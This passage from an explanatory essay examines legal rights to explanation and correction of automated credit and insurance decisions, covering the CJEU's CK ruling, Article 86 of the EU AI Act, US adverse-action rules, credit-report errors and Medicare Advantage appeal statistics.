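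Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain how it had scored CK. The agency went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, but lost in October 2019. Vienna's city council then declined to enforce the ruling because it thought the agency had already told CK enough. CK challenged the council's decision, and an expert appointed by the Vienna court said she should get her data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data lead to the same value. The expert also wanted her to see the scores the agency had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

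The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency "actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. A formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency must give this explanation even if its method is complex. Because its account contradicted the assessment it had given the phone company, it must also explain the difference.

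The judgment comes close to recourse in one sentence, where the CJEU says that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is very nearly a counterfactual explanation, but the CJEU treats it as one acceptable form of explanation, not a required one. It also concerns a decision already made. If CK learned that she would have passed with a different address and then moved house, the judgment would not oblige anyone to give her a contract.

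The explanation is instead meant to let her contest the decision. The expert's list of the data behind her score begins with her date of birth, address and sex, and she might have been able to challenge a refusal based on her age or sex.

The CJEU also held that an agency that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, but the CJEU held that a country may not fix the result in advance.

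This arrangement probably reduces accuracy very little. A judge can check the agency's account against the real formula without publishing it, whereas in the Kenyan experiment public disclosure made the rule's predictions worse. People can still work out a rule if enough of them pool their individual explanations, as the volunteers who donated their SCHUFA data tried to do. The larger weakness is delay. Few people would pursue a dispute over €10 a month for the more than five years that passed between the Austrian ruling of 2019 and the CJEU's answer.

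### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers decisions made with little or no human involvement. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output. It entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act. The law firm Cobalt notes that these include recruitment and creditworthiness assessment.

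The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects it to have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) wants the explanations to be good enough for people to use them to challenge decisions. Article 86 contains no right to a correction, a review or advice.

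It is hard to say whether people can already use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), had come into force a week earlier. For the uses listed in Annex III, it postpones the rules that classify high-risk systems, and most duties of the companies that make or use them, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment does not postpone. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that were not yet in force and that the amendment left unchanged apply from 2 August 2026. On a plain reading, that includes Article 86.

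A bank could still raise two objections to a request for an explanation under Article 86. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The amended Act also applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect only if they later change the design significantly. Public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. A bank that keeps using the same scoring system might therefore argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86, even after 2027. A court may have to settle this, and until then the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

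### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, normally give a lender 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses her, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her only that she did not reach the required score is not enough.

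A lender must give its real reasons, but they can be very short. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's residence was too short, and the lender never has to state how much longer it should have been.

The commentary also leaves lenders some choice over which reasons to give. A lender that uses a scoring system may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who just passed, or those on which she fell furthest below all applicants. Suppose she has 45 points and needs 60:

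| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 15 | 22 | 24 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 15 | 23 |
| Recent payments | 20 | 26 | 25 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method produces income and recent payments, while the second produces length of credit history and income. Both lists are accurate and lawful, but neither includes the fact that the applicant is 15 points short. She may start paying her bills on time if she reads the first list, or conclude that she can only wait if she reads the second.

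A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender refuses someone because of a credit report. The lender must name the credit bureau that supplied the report and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it. If she disputes something, the bureau usually has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it cannot verify. Neither law gives her a general right to have a person at the lender reconsider the application.

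### Federal guidance in late 2026

Complex models make it harder to state accurate reasons. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, took the position that lenders may not use a model if they can't give the specific reasons for its refusals. Guidance of this kind can change between administrations, but the statute and the regulation require lenders to give reasons regardless.

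In 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued new guidance on model risk with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. At the same time, the OCC (2026) rescinded its 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance. Examiners therefore lost a document written specifically for the kind of model lenders use to refuse loan applicants.

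In November the OCC followed with a framework for examining banks' use of AI, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the agency uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, following a recent executive order. The framework lists credit decisions first among the activities it covers and gives less than a page to compliance (OCC, 2026). Examiners may use it to decide what to look at, but it sets no expectations for banks.

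Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework ignores the risk of AI models turning down creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group also objects that it does not hold boards and senior managers responsible for AI risks, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). A week earlier, the group had called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models.

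The first demand overlaps with what the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires, and a handbook for examiners could not have created a new right for applicants. The demand for audits is stronger, because a refused applicant sees only a short list of reasons and can't check whether they actually led to the refusal. CK discovered that her explanation was wrong only because it so plainly contradicted the refusal.

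### What a list of reasons takes for granted

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) point out that American reason lists and counterfactual explanations both explain a decision by naming only a few features, and are useful only under assumptions that are easy to overlook.

One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Someone whose income is too low might find a better-paid job, but if the bank also counts years with the same employer, the new job resets that feature to zero.

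Another assumption is that the data show how hard different changes are to make. Wachter and colleagues' formula, for instance, treats a change to a feature as small if people in the data differ widely on that feature. But incomes differ widely because people have different jobs, skills and luck, and that doesn't make it easy for any one person to earn more.

Both kinds of explanation also treat features as if they mattered only to the decision at hand. A second job may get someone a loan but make her lose a benefit that depends on her income, or evenings with her children, and the bank doesn't know about either loss.

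The remaining assumptions concern the model. It has to stay the same while people act, but retraining often changes it. It also has to be monotonic, meaning that an increase in a favourable feature, such as income, never counts against an applicant. Otherwise someone who is told to earn £45,000 and manages £50,000 could be refused again. Finally, its output has to be a plain yes or no. Many lenders instead approve people at different interest rates, so the smallest change that gets an applicant a loan may get them an expensive one.

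Fixing these problems creates others. To give advice that fits an applicant's life, a bank would have to learn a great deal about her or make choices for her, although the advice was meant to respect her autonomy. Whoever chooses which features to name in an explanation also gains power over what she does next. In Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez's model, the bank uses this power to recommend the change that earns the bank the most. Fuller explanations would limit that power, but they would also reveal more of the bank's model.

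These objections weaken the case for recourse much more than the case for correction. A woman who has never paid late and is given "recent late payments" as a reason can tell that her file is wrong without knowing how hard that feature is to change or whether the model will be the same next year.

### Errors in credit reports

The best-known evidence on how often credit reports are wrong comes from a study that the US Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in 2012. The commission recruited 1,001 people from a random sample of those with credit records. Someone who knew how to read credit reports helped each participant check her reports from the three national bureaus for errors that could affect her credit score. Participants then disputed any errors they found, and the researchers had the scores recalculated after the bureaus replied.

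| Result | Share of all participants |
|---|---|
| Found at least one error that might matter | 26% |
| A bureau changed at least one report after a dispute | 21% |
| Credit score changed | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | 5.2% |

Lenders use risk tiers, which are bands of scores, to set prices, so about one person in twenty had probably been at risk of paying too much for credit because of a mistake in their file. Since most American adults have a credit record, even this small share is a very large number of people.

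Harmful errors on file are probably more common among people whom lenders refuse, because such errors make refusal more likely. Suppose that 5% of applicants have a harmful error, and that a bank refuses 60% of them but only 20% of everyone else. Of every 1,000 applicants, it refuses 30 with an error and 190 without one, so nearly 14% of the people it refuses have a harmful error.

A bureau may change a report that was accurate, since it must delete any information it can't verify, and it may refuse to change one that was wrong. In a follow-up that the Commission published in 2015, nearly 70% of the participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved still believed that at least some of the information was inaccurate. The study didn't check who later repaid their debts, so it shows how often corrections change scores but not how many lending mistakes they prevent.

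Correcting errors in credit files should lead to fewer mistaken lending decisions. Suppose a hundred people each have a 90% chance of repaying, but their files contain other people's defaults, which make that chance look like 60%. A bank that requires 80% refuses them all, and about 90 of those refusals are mistakes. Once the credit bureau removes the wrong entries, the bank approves all hundred and makes about ten mistakes, even though the applicants' finances haven't changed.

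To the bank, a correction resembles a defiant response, which by the earlier test adds mistakes if fewer than half of the people making it would have repaid anyway. Gaming attracts people who probably would not repay, whereas correction helps people whom the bank has underrated.

By the same test, a right to correction can make lending decisions less accurate. If a hundred people with a 40% chance of repaying dispute defaults that really are theirs, the bureau may delete the entries because the original lenders fail to reply in time. If the bank then approves these people instead of refusing them, its mistakes rise from 40 refusals of people who would have repaid to 60 loans to people who won't. People also have good reason to look for errors that hurt them and little reason to report a forgotten debt, so disputes remove false refusals but leave the false approvals that come from errors in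 an applicant's favour.

### Appeals against refused treatment

Appeals can also raise accuracy by letting people add evidence that the original decision did not take into account. The largest set of figures on appeals comes from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide publicly funded health cover to older and disabled Americans. For many treatments, doctors must first get the insurer's approval. According to the health policy organisation KFF, insurers decided about 53 million requests for approval in 2024 and fully or partly refused about 4.1 million. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed about 81% of those.

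The insurers' reports behind these figures don't show which decisions involved an algorithm, and federal rules require a doctor or another qualified professional to review a request before the insurer refuses it as medically unnecessary. Software may still sort the requests or predict how long a patient will need care. In 2024, a US Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare, the largest insurer, went from refusing 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 to refusing 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process. Automation may have contributed to the increase, but the insurer also made other changes in those years.

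A reversal rate of 81% covers only the refusals that were appealed, so it does not show that four out of five of all refusals are wrong. Patients' families treated a reversal rate as an error rate when they sued UnitedHealthcare's parent company in 2023. They alleged that a tool for predicting the length of care is wrong 90% of the time, because that is the share of refusals reversed on appeal, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. The company denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. Even if both numbers are right, they provide almost no information about the 99.8% of patients who did not appeal.

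If a share $a$ of refused people appeal and a share $r$ of the appeals succeed, the share $e$ of all refusals that were wrong can lie anywhere in the range

$$ar \;\le\; e \;\le\; ar+(1-a)$$

Of every 1,000 refusals in the Medicare Advantage figures, about 93 were overturned on appeal, 22 were upheld and 885 were never appealed. Assuming the reviewers always decided correctly, the true error rate could be anywhere from 9%, if all 885 unappealed refusals were right, to 98%, if all of them were wrong.

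The low end is more plausible than it may look, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and doctors can often tell which cases are strong. For a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department reviewed a random sample of 250 refusals, whether or not they had been appealed, by 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers from one week in 2019. The report estimated that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules.

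A 13% error rate among refusals is compatible with an 81% reversal rate on appeal. At that error rate, 130 of every 1,000 refusals would be wrong. If 93 of those 130 patients appealed and won, and 22 of the other 870 appealed and lost, the results would match the 2024 figures. This is only an illustration, because the two sources cover different years. A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was unreasonable, because the doctor may have sent in a missing test result with the appeal.

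The Federal Trade Commission's study contains the same contrast. About four in five people who disputed something in their credit reports got a change, but those who got a change made up only 21% of all participants. The Commission could calculate the 21% figure because it had checked every participant's reports, including those of people who would never have complained.

An insurer could estimate how often its refusals are wrong by having independent doctors review a random sample of them. With 400 cases and an error rate near 13%, the estimate would be accurate to within about three percentage points. A bank could check a random sample of refused applicants' files for mistakes, which would cost far less than lending to some of those applicants at random. The bank would learn how many refusals were based on wrong data, but not how many of the applicants with accurate files would have repaid.
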